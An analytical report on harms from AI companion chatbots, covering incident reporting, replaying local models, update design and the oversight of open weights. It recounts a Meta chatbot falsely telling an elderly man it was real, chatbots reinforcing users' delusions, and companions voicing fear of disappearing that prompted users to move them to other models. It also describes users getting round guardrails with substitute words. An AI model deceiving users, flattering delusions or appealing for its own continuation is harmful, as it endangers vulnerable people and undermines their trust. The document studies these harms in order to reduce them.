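Relatives often discover a chatbot relationship by accident. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with cognitive problems after a stroke, set out for New York to meet a woman he knew online. He fell on the way and died of his injuries three days later. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) recounts that his family later discovered the woman was a chatbot made by Meta. In the transcripts, it had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address. Reuters made the case public in August 2025.

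Doctors have begun to publish cases too. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital in Britain with delusions, hallucinations and a week of total insomnia. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a slight fever, and her doctors looked extensively for a physical illness, so the chatbot is not the only possible explanation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania had another likely cause, a substance he had taken. Shah and Morrin add that most earlier accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions came from the news media.

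Case reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it did, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review. The review also notes that some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that nobody else could get. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints against OpenAI from two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. But the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed, because the eight states coordinated their complaints, which share lawyers and long identical passages.

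### Where the evidence came from

The table shows the sources of the main facts in three cases, all involving chatbots that run on company servers.

| Case | Company records | The user's device | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide in 2025 | OpenAI's account of his full chat history | The conversations his father found on his iPhone | The circumstances of his death |
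| Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025 | None released to his mother's estate by December 2025 | None reported | Conversations he had posted on social media |
| The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's report | None | Thousands of messages | Her symptoms, which her parents and doctors observed |

Raine's parents allege in their complaint, quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the last image Raine uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

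OpenAI used the same history to defend itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. Both sides' figures could be accurate, but someone who saw only a few pages chosen by one side could not weigh them against each other.

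The evidence about Soelberg is much more limited. Courthouse News reports that the complaint by his mother's estate cites conversations with ChatGPT that he posted on social media. In them, ChatGPT endorsed his belief that people were spying on him. Fortune (2025) reports that the public conversations include no discussion of his killing himself or his mother, and that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the rest.

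If Raine had used a local companion, his father could still have found the conversations, and the family could have produced risk scores for them with OpenAI's moderation tool, which is available to any developer. But they could not have argued that the company had seen the warnings and failed to act, which is an important part of their case. If Soelberg had used a local companion, his estate might have been better off, because the full history would have been on his own device and not held by the company the estate was suing.

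None of these cases involved a companion running on the user's own device, and there appears to be no widely reported case that did. The nearest is probably the death of a Belgian man in 2023 after weeks of talking to a character in the app Chai. The character used a model derived from GPT-J, which has open weights, but the model ran on Chai's servers.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that local companions are safer. Suppose 50 serious cases involving cloud companions had become public, and local companions had one-hundredth as many users. If local companions were equally harmful and their cases equally likely to become public, the expected number of known local cases would be 0.5, and the chance of none would be 61%.

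### How much goes unreported

In a 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Even in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. Under-reporting was worse for medical devices. In 1986, before hospitals had to report serious events, the US General Accounting Office found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and that people were less likely to report the more serious ones.

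In an earlier example, an offline app with 5,000 users mishandled about 39 crises a year. If people reported 6% of them, the maker would receive about two reports a year. If they reported 1%, it would receive one about every two and a half years.

Those rates come mostly from doctors and hospitals. Comparable measurements for companions don't seem to exist, but there are good reasons to expect fewer reports. A user who loves a companion has to treat it as a faulty product in order to complain, and may fear that the maker will respond by changing its personality. Some users also hide the relationship. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis who came to spend most evenings alone with an AI. His parents noticed that he had become secretive, but parents in that position may not know what the chatbot is writing.

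After a user dies, a relative has to learn that an AI companion was involved, get into the device, find the conversation intact and decide to report it. If each of these four steps happened half the time, one death in 16 would lead to a report. With a cloud service, the company may have the conversation even if the phone is locked or lost.

Doctors could find some of the missing cases by asking patients about chatbot use, as Shah and Morrin urge. If a patient uses a local companion, the doctor would also need to ask which app and model they use, and suggest that they save the conversation before the software deletes it.

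Public databases of AI incidents provide little evidence about emotionally supportive AI that runs on the user's own device. In the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, editors group press reports and other submissions about the same event and record who allegedly made, deployed and was harmed by the system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that participation in such databases is voluntary and that they do not work together well. They also contain mostly what journalists consider newsworthy, so they will probably include a death that leads to a lawsuit but almost certainly not a woman's gradual withdrawal from her friends because of an offline app. Even when a case involving on-device AI reaches a database,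 the entry is unlikely to identify the exact model, because newspapers seldom print such details.

### A report that starts at the device

An app could help users and relatives by preparing most of a report itself. The in-app reporting button that Google already requires could open the form. For example, the woman who wrote to her companion that she could not see a reason to keep going survives, and a week later she and her sister report the reply she received. Their report might look like this.

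| Part | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | A 64-character code that matches the maker's March release | Which model file was running, and whether anyone had altered it |
| Software versions | App 2.4, its model-running program and the phone's operating system | Which instructions and crisis check the app was using |
| Character description | "Rowan, a loyal friend who always takes your side" | Whether the character's instructions encouraged the reply |
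| Settings | Temperature 0.8, top 40 tokens, seed 51173, crisis-check threshold 0.7 | How the app selected words, and how sensitive its check was |
| Consented excerpt | Twelve messages, with two gaps marked, and the three stored memories in the prompt | What the model was responding to |
| Outcome | Hospital treatment that night; her sister was present | How serious the harm was, and who observed it |

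The *fingerprint* is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from every byte of a file. Changing a single number in the model changes the code. Compressed copies therefore have different fingerprints from the original, so a maker needs to publish a list with the fingerprint of each copy it ships. Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading open models, already displays this code for each large file. An app that uses a platform model generally cannot read the model file, so it would have to record the operating system's version instead.

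The dispute over Raine's messages suggests that the app should also include how many times it had shown a helpline during the previous month. Without that total, an excerpt could make the companion look more or less careful in crises than it usually was.

Some harms take time to appear, so the form should let the sender update the outcome. It should also accept "unknown" as an answer, because a report that an AI companion may have contributed to a death is useful even when nobody is sure it did.

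### Replaying the conversation

With these details, an investigator can often recreate the reply. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the app picks one at random. The *temperature* controls how often the app picks less likely tokens. In the example, the app considers only the 40 most likely tokens. The *seed* is the number that starts the sequence of random choices. The same model file, prompt, software, settings and seed should produce the same reply on the same type of phone.

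The result may vary on a different type of phone because chips can round numbers slightly differently, and if the rounding changes one token, the rest of the reply may change too. In that case, the investigator can run the prompt many times with different seeds to see how often the fault occurs. If 24 of 200 replies were dangerous, the model's estimated rate on that prompt would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. A maker deciding whether to fix the fault would find this rate more useful than an exact copy of one reply.

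The model file can also help to expose a forged excerpt. Many programs for running models at home let users edit the model's replies, and someone could do this before sending a complaint. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. If the app considers only the 40 likeliest tokens, any other token has a probability of zero. An investigator can feed the excerpt through the model and check each token in turn. A token outside the top 40 probably means that someone edited the reply or that part of the prompt is missing. Passing the check doesn't prove that a reply is genuine, because a forger could run the same model repeatedly until it produced the desired text.

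Investigators can also change one component at a time to find the cause. In the example, they could run the prompt another 200 times without Rowan's description, and 200 times with the description but the uncompressed model. If the dangerous replies fell from 24 to 3 without the description but only to 22 with the uncompressed model, the description would be the likely cause. The app's maker could then fix the problem by rewriting a few lines of the description.

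### Why cloud models are harder to replay

Outsiders can rarely do any of this with a cloud model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they disclose about changes after release. The score covered up to 29 questions per company, such as whether users can choose an exact version that will not change. The average score was 44% of the maximum.

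All nine companies put some kind of version in their models' names, and seven published numerical safety results. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one the company had tested. None of the seven companies that ran a consumer chatbot disclosed which exact version the chatbot was using. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it replaced the model behind it in ten documented releases. A family investigating a conversation from the start of that period could later send the same message to "deepseek-chat" and get a reply from a different model.

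Some cloud services let developers set a seed, but Abraham and Bucknall explain that this reduces random variation only while the company offers the same version of the model. Once that version is retired, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven services that host other companies' models. One of them, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which shows that cloud services can support replay.

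One researcher did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence. The scores cover only what outsiders can see, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal archives, which a court could order it to disclose.

The study left out downloadable models with no hosted service, because a company cannot silently change a file on someone else's computer. The advantage of a fixed file is greatest for companions that users assemble themselves and for offline toys. Updates can overwrite models bundled with an app or built into a platform, so someone has to keep the old versions. An app's maker could archive every model file it releases, and each incident report would need to include only the file's fingerprint. For platform models, Apple and Google would have to keep the archive and let investigators use it.

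### Who should receive the report

The app's maker is the obvious first recipient of an incident report, because it can change the character's instructions and the crisis check. But the maker may have gone out of business or may ignore the report. The fault could also be in a model that another company trained and a volunteer compressed. An app store can put pressure on the maker but usually cannot fix anything itself. Users should not have to work out which of them to contact.

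Software security has a similar problem, because one flaw can affect many companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, has helped researchers report such flaws to the right companies since 1988. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system like this for AI, with a standard report form, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a centre to send each report to every company affected. Ziosi and colleagues note that central reporting could also help regulators and civil-society groups spot patterns of failure.

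A coordinator of this kind would suit local companions well. It would receive the woman's full report, replay the conversation, and then send each company only what it needed:

- The app's maker would get the technical details, the test results and an invented conversation that triggers the same fault.
- The model's developer would get the same if the fault also appeared without the app's character description.
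- The store would hear about the case if the maker had not responded within a set time, perhaps 30 days.

For a self-assembled companion, the coordinator could write to the model's developer and to the site that hosts the character description. Neither could correct the user's copy, but the site could add a warning for anyone who downloads the description later. If the app were a medical device, its maker would also have to follow the mandatory reporting rules.

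The main difficulty is funding. A coordinator would need staff who can read distressing conversations and run many different models. Fees from large app makers could cover the cost, but they would give the coordinator a reason to be lenient with those companies, so public funding would be safer.

### Consent, deletion and other people in the conversation

Someone who has just been through a crisis is in a poor position to decide whether strangers may read about it. The app could save the report on the phone and ask again a few days later whether to share it. It should ask separately about the technical details and the conversation, because the technical details are useful by themselves. For example, five complaints about versions with the same fingerprint would give the maker good reason to test that version again.

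Even the technical details in a report can identify someone. A model the user has trained further has its own fingerprint, so anyone could link two reports from that user. A character description may portray a real person, such as a late husband. The sender should be able to check these details as well as the messages.

Users could also decide in advance what happens to their conversations if they die. Apple's Legacy Contact feature lets a chosen person request much of the data in someone's iCloud account after their death. An offline companion that keeps its conversations out of backups would need its own version, such as a second key to the log that the user gives to a friend.

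The conversation will often mention people who never agreed to be in it. The woman may have written about her sister's divorce or accused her boss of harassment. Software can replace their names, but a colleague might still recognise the boss from the details. This is a strong reason for the coordinator to pass on an invented conversation instead of the real one.

After reproducing the fault, the coordinator could delete the excerpt and keep only the technical details and the outcome, because long-term storage would be risky. Browning describes how a hacker stole a large database of users' conversations, many of them sexually explicit, from the companion service Muah.ai in 2024. The coordinator could also give the sender a random receipt code for withdrawing the report without an account.

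Courts can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, although most of those users had nothing to do with the case. VentureBeat reported that the judge described the order as temporary, and the obligation ended that September. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reports that a court also ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

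### Access by police and courts

Courts can order a cloud provider to release a user's conversations with a chatbot, as a recent case shows. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government sued the company for negligence. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of her ChatGPT conversations, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that ChatGPT is covered by the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts companies from disclosing users' communications.

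With an offline companion, the only log would have been on her device. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after an arrest, under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*. American courts disagree about whether a judge can make a suspect reveal the passcode. In Britain, police can obtain a legal notice requiring someone to unlock encrypted data, and refusing is a crime. A party to a civil lawsuit may also have to hand over relevant conversations from their own device.

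Sending an incident report creates a second copy of the conversation, which a court could demand from the coordinator. A woman who fears that her former husband will use the conversation in a custody dispute would have good reason not to send a report. American health research partly solves this problem with certificates of confidentiality, issued by the National Institutes of Health, which let researchers refuse most legal demands for information that identifies participants. A legislature could give the coordinator similar protection.

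The Tumbler Ridge case shows the danger of making that protection too broad, because the plaintiffs are relying on conversations that OpenAI tried to keep secret. The law could instead protect only the coordinator's copy, so courts could still order a party to produce the original from the device, as if nobody had sent a report.

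## Studies of users facing updates, withdrawals and do-it-yourself companions

When an investigator traces a dangerous reply to a faulty model or character description, someone still has to get a corrected version onto the devices of people who may not want it. A woman who has confided in a companion for a year may feel that a safety fix has changed a friend. If she holds the model file herself, nobody can make her accept the fix.

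### How a correction reaches each kind of companion

Apple and Google can correct a *platform model* on a very large number of phones, but not all at once. Apple's model changes with the operating system, so people who postpone a system update keep the old model, as do people whose phones are too old for the new system. Users of the same companion app may therefore be talking to different versions of the model. The app's developer can't replace the model, but can rewrite the instructions the app gives it to work around a fault.

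With a *bundled model*, the developer sends the correction through the app store, and most phones install it automatically unless the user has turned this off. A new model can be a gigabyte or more, and a phone may delay the download until it has Wi-Fi. The character's instructions and the crisis check's settings take up only a few kilobytes, and a developer who keeps the weights in a separate download can correct them without making users download the model again.

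Connected companion hardware usually accepts only software digitally signed by its manufacturer. This stops strangers from tampering with a child's toy, but it also prevents anyone else from repairing the toy if the manufacturer closes.

A *self-assembled companion* has no built-in way to get updates. The model, the program and the character card come from different places, and programs such as Ollama don't replace a downloaded model unless the user asks. When someone finds a fault, the user has to hear about it, work out that her copy has it, and find a better file.

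### Why nobody can recall published weights

In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the files from the computers of people who already had them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats irreversible release as a defining feature of open models. A company can publish a closed model at any time, but can't take it back afterwards. A corrected version helps only those who choose to adopt it. Volunteers also compress, retrain and combine popular models, and correcting the original doesn't change these versions. Their makers would have to rebuild them, and may have lost interest.

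### Replika in 2023

The companion app Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, shortly after Italy's data protection authority acted against the company. Fabes (2026) recounts in *Me and My Bot* that users described losing a partner, and that moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. Replika's chief executive later acknowledged that users felt their companion's personality was gone. Within weeks the company began to restore the feature, letting people who had joined before February switch back to the January version.

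Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in 2024 using Reddit posts and experiments. They found that the update made users feel their companion was no longer the same individual, and that those who felt this were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Users felt this way even though the app still worked and they still had their accounts, their companion's name and their saved messages.

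Fabes's own study suggests that continuity is a common concern even without a crisis. He collected 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities and had three language models label each one. Of the 2,500 posts about the writer's own companion, 21% were mainly about memory, changes in personality, or comparing and switching services. His search terms favoured the language of attachment, so less devoted users may care less about continuity.

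### The retirement of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar protest against OpenAI over GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored it after users objected. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

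Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined the first protest through 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Moving Rui's saved memories to another model would not have helped that user.

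Lai also tested whether people objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. Of the 31 posts that described it in the strongest terms, such as "forced", 52% also demanded rights, choice or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice only mildly or not at all. Expressions of grief did not increase similarly in the strongly worded posts. This is some evidence that asking users first would reduce one kind of anger, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and people who write "forced" may be more inclined to talk about rights anyway.

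Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to sort the posts, and it found specific demands in 27,560 of them. In 46% of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Wu has so far published checks only on the sorting of users' reasons, so the smaller categories may be unreliable.

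Both studies took their posts from a hashtag campaign to keep GPT-4o. People who preferred GPT-5, or who quietly moved on, had little reason to use the hashtag. Some people did welcome the change. One survey respondent in another study from the same period said the new model had made a companion clearer and less prone to flattery.

All of this evidence comes from cloud services, whose users could protest but couldn't keep the old version. Users of local companions may feel the same way about a change, but many of them can decline to install it. A maker of a local companion therefore has more reason than OpenAI to care whether users will accept a safety fix.

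### Moving a companion to another model

The survey respondent took part in *Large Language Lovers*, a study by Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026). The researchers interviewed 13 people, analysed 43 survey responses, and collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They received 502 survey responses but discarded most as spam or poor in quality.

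When an update changed a companion, participants tried to restore its old manner. Some repeated phrases from earlier conversations, and others wrote instructions meant to keep the guardrails from interfering. Several copied their instructions and records of the relationship to another service, usually a cloud chatbot such as Claude, Grok or Gemini. One interviewee moved a companion to a local model.

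Another interviewee typed "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off ChatGPT's guardrails. Users who find a crisis check on their phone intrusive could similarly learn which words trigger it and use others, and the maker would never see the new vocabulary.

Some companions also produced messages about being afraid of disappearing, which may have encouraged their users to move them. A maker planning to retire a model could test for such messages by having invented users mention the coming change.

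Lee and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to end relationships with AI companions when guardrails tighten. Their evidence supports this for committed users, but they recruited mostly from companion communities, where people who had given up their companions would be harder to find.

### Chinese users whose companions disappeared

In the summer of 2026, three large Chinese chatbot services retired the characters their users had created. Tencent's Yuanbao did so at the end of June, and Alibaba's Qianwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed in July, around the time China's rules on human-like AI took effect. The rules did not ban virtual partners for adults, and other companion apps kept operating, so users disagreed about whether to blame the government or the companies.

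Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They closely read 89 posts from April to August, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They paraphrased all quotations to protect the people who wrote them.

Many users saved their conversations and tried to recreate the companion elsewhere, with mixed results. One user found that the companion still had details from earlier conversations after the move and that talking felt natural. Another said the new version referred to events that had never happened. A third compared the move to losing a lover for a second time.

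Some users considered rebuilding their companions on their own computers. One person who described a local version said that it had limited ability to start conversations and that reproducing the familiar emotional manner took work. Another warned that a home-made chat window connected to a company's model was not a local companion, because the company could still cut off access. When someone recommended rebuilding locally, another user replied that they had no computer. The next suggestion was to save the records first and rebuild later.

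Users could follow that advice only where the company gave them enough time. Doubao said that users could view and save their characters' information and histories for three months after the shutdown. According to Qianwen's notices, access would end with the service. A complete export and a long deadline would help both users who want to rebuild their companion and those who only want a keepsake.

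The study's evidence is weakest for the period after the shutdown. By the time Yuan and colleagues collected the discussions, 31 of the 120 posts they had selected were no longer available, including 14 of the 34 from after the shutdown. People who successfully rebuilt their companions may also have stopped posting about them.

### Do stricter cloud rules push people towards local companions?

Critics of regulation sometimes argue that strict rules for cloud companions will drive users to private systems with no safeguards. These studies show that some people consider or make this move, but can't show how many.

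Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, one of whom had moved to a local model. If the researchers had chosen the 13 at random from everyone with an AI companion, the 95% confidence interval for the share who have moved to a local model would be 0.2% to 36%. They did not choose at random, so the true share is even more uncertain.

Studies of the GPT-4o protest have larger numbers but less direct evidence of people moving to local systems. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives, and most of those alternatives may not have been local. In another 976 posts, users asked for GPT-4o to be preserved long term or made available for independent use, which includes local use and open weights but also keeping old versions available. Lai likewise found few accounts of people moving elsewhere. These figures could undercount people who have settled into local systems,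 because they have less reason to join a protest against OpenAI.

There is even less evidence about the effects of rules. OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o, and it is unclear how far regulation determined what the Chinese companies did. These users lost a companion or saw its character change, which is much more disruptive than seeing a legally required helpline notice. None of these studies shows that such a notice would make people leave.

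The size of the effect matters because a small movement could be harmless overall while a larger one could cancel a rule's benefits. Suppose a rule reduces the risk of harm on cloud services by a fraction a, and people who move to local companions face k times the original cloud risk. If a share d of users move, total harm falls only when

(1 − d)(1 − a) + dk < 1, which means d < a / (a + k − 1).

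If the rule reduces risk by 10% and local companions are twice as risky, the rule still helps as long as fewer than about 9% of users move to them. If local companions are five times as risky, the limit is about 2.4%. Nobody has measured this ratio, k, and it may be below 1 for some people, such as those who would otherwise have no confidential place to talk.

Researchers could measure d by asking companion users where their model runs, before and after a law takes effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, they would need about 3,800 companion users in each round. If 27% of adults use companions, as Rainie and Husser found among American internet users, researchers would have to screen about 14,000 people each time. They would also need a comparison group in places without the law, since local models are improving and might attract more users anyway.

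### When the maker closes

Moxie was a talking robot that the Californian company Embodied sold for about $800 to help children practise social skills. It needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through, and that the robots would soon stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research that found the closure caused substantial distress, because the company had encouraged attachment without preparing anyone for the end.

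Embodied then offered owners a final update that let the robot connect to OpenMoxie, open-source software that runs on a home computer. Owners had to install the update while the company's servers were still available. OpenMoxie used OpenAI's models through an account that the owner set up, so the robot still relied on a cloud service to talk.

A fully offline Moxie would have kept talking after the company closed, which would have spared many children a sudden loss. It would also have kept all its faults, because nobody would have been left to receive complaints, test the model or sign a corrective update.

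A manufacturer could prepare for going out of business by arranging for an independent organisation to hold its source code, model files and signing key. That organisation could then test repairs written by volunteers and sign those that passed. Publishing the key would be cheaper but riskier, because anyone could then produce software that a child's toy would accept. The organisation would need money, which the manufacturer could set aside from each sale.

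### Updates that attached users might accept

The choice of update design affects how quickly a fix arrives and how much of the companion it changes.

| Design | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Reaches most connected devices quickly | Can change a companion overnight without the user's agreement |
| Optional | Lets the user choose whether and when to change | Leaves the fault in place for anyone who declines or misses the notice |
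| Staged | Gives a bad update to a few people first | May finish before anyone reports a rare harm |
| Reversible | Lets users return to a familiar version | Can bring back the old fault |
| Safety component only | Leaves the character and its model alone | Cannot correct a harmful tendency in the model itself |

App stores already support staged releases. Apple lets a developer offer an automatic update to 1% of users on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% over the next five days, and to everyone on the seventh. The developer can pause the rollout if something goes wrong.

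A phased release is a good way to catch crashes but a poor way to catch mishandled crises. In the earlier example of an offline app with 5,000 users, 0.15% of whom are in crisis each week, the new version would get about 630 user-weeks of use in the first six days. Even if it mishandled every crisis, it would fail only about once on average. If people report 6% of such failures, the maker would have about a one-in-18 chance of hearing of any before the update reached everyone. Testing with simulated crises is a much better way to find this kind of fault, and the maker can do it before releasing anything.

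Making updates reversible may prolong some users' distress. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people on five Reddit forums described the end of an AI relationship, starting from 307,717 posts. Users who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix the companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure. These patterns in what people wrote don't prove that reversibility was the cause. Still, makers should tell users whether a change can be reversed and, if so, exactly how and until when.

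Users can notice a change even when only the safety component is replaced, although this seems the gentlest option. OpenAI left GPT-4o in place but switched to another model during sensitive conversations, and users objected to getting a different voice when they were upset. In Wu's data, 21% of posts that made a specific demand opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, including this switching. A local companion could instead keep the character's reply and add a clearly separate message from the app. But if the reply itself is dangerous, the app has to block it, whatever the user prefers.

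A reasonable compromise would be to install urgent changes to the crisis check automatically and ask before changing the character. The maker could let people keep the old model for a stated period, with the new check running beside it, unless the old model was too dangerous to keep. This would require more testing, but even a small company could manage it. A set of 120 simulated conversations takes about 13 hours on one phone, so a maker supporting four old models would need about 52 hours of phone time for every new check.

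### Lessons from home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have shown how a community can maintain software that no company supplies. They need insulin to survive, but too much can kill them. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. In 2015, before companies sold such systems widely, Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and Ben West published the design of one called OpenAPS. Other volunteers later produced Loop for iPhones and AndroidAPS for Android phones.

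The developers share code and instructions, and each user assembles a working system. As with a self-assembled companion, there is no manufacturer to recall the system. As a safeguard, AndroidAPS requires new users to complete learning objectives before it unlocks fully automatic dosing. Users also report faults publicly so volunteers can correct the shared code, but each user still has to install the new version.

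The FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices in May 2019, after a patient using a combination of them received too much insulin and needed medical treatment. The next month, Medtronic recalled some older pumps because someone nearby could potentially change their settings by radio. Home-built systems relied on the same weakness to control the pumps. Some users would have had to give up the system they had built to accept the safer replacement, and owners of self-assembled companions could face a similar choice.

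Volunteers also helped produce evidence. Users can donate their records to the OpenAPS Data Commons, which shares them with researchers. In 2021 John Lum and colleagues reported that among 558 people who used Loop for six months, average time in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73%. The following year, Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published a randomised trial with 97 participants. Those using an open-source system spent 14 percentage points more time in the target range than those using a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop from a nonprofit organisation that could take responsibility for it.

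The comparison with companions fails in several ways. A glucose sensor gives a reading every few minutes, and a bad dose usually shows up within hours, but no sensor measures whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot, and that change may take months. People with diabetes want to detect a dangerous dose, whereas a lonely user may enjoy the replies that are harming her. Donated glucose readings also reveal much less about a person than donated conversations would.

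Companion software is also harder to standardise. Thousands of people can run the same dosing algorithm and pool their experience, but two companions may have different models, memories and character cards, so one person's good result is weak evidence that another person will have one. The FDA could judge Tidepool Loop by its effect on blood glucose, but there is no similar agreement about what a safe friendship with a machine should achieve.

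One part of the insulin model could still work if people donated test results instead of conversations. A hobbyist could test her companion overnight on a standard set of invented crises, then share the scores and the model's fingerprint. Others could see which combinations tended to fail. The donors would probably be more careful than most users, so the results would be better for finding faults than for estimating how common they are.

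### Oversight when nobody can observe use

Developers can't monitor an open model once it is released, so Tse and colleagues want them to do more beforehand. Their framework, a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, recommends that developers test what a model can do after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards, and consider releasing it in stages or only to approved users. It also recommends that they try to build protections into the weights, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

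They suggest that developers gather information indirectly after release by studying how people misuse similar models on cloud services, monitoring altered versions that appear on public sites, and sharing warnings and incident reports with other companies. They acknowledge that these methods do not show developers how people actually use the released model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, likewise treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in its coverage because its ratings rely on evidence from commercial providers.

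The framework was not designed for companions, and concentrates on models near the frontier and on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It recommends lighter measures for models well below the frontier. These would usually include a model small enough for a phone, although it might harm a lonely person as much as a larger one. Filtering the training data can remove instructions for making a weapon, but it would help less with companions because they learn to express affection from ordinary novels and conversations.

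Some of the framework's weaker safeguards may be more useful for companions than for the dangers it addresses. For example, a separate model that screens replies won't stop a determined attacker, because anyone who has the weights can switch it off. But most people who want company are not attackers, and many would probably leave on a well-designed crisis check that came with the model.

### What model-hosting sites can do

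Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models and the developers who build on those models as the main remaining points of control. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading it, or put a warning on its page. In 2022 Hugging Face restricted and then blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on offensive forum posts, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times.

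Login requirements can also give the publisher a list of the accounts that obtained the model, which it could use to send something like a recall notice if someone later finds a serious fault. The list would reveal nothing about anyone's conversations, but it would disclose who had downloaded a companion model, which some people would want to keep private. The notice would also miss anyone who got the model from a friend or from a copy on another site. Tse and colleagues note that the original conditions of use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

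The programs that run models could warn people about faulty ones without a list of users' names. Hosting sites could jointly publish the fingerprints of models with known faults, and a program such as Ollama could download the whole list each week and compare it with the files on the user's device. Nobody else would learn which models she had. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, a list of 10,000 models would take up 320 kilobytes. The program should warn the user and suggest a replacement, but leave the decision to her. The list would miss retrained copies because their fingerprints differ.
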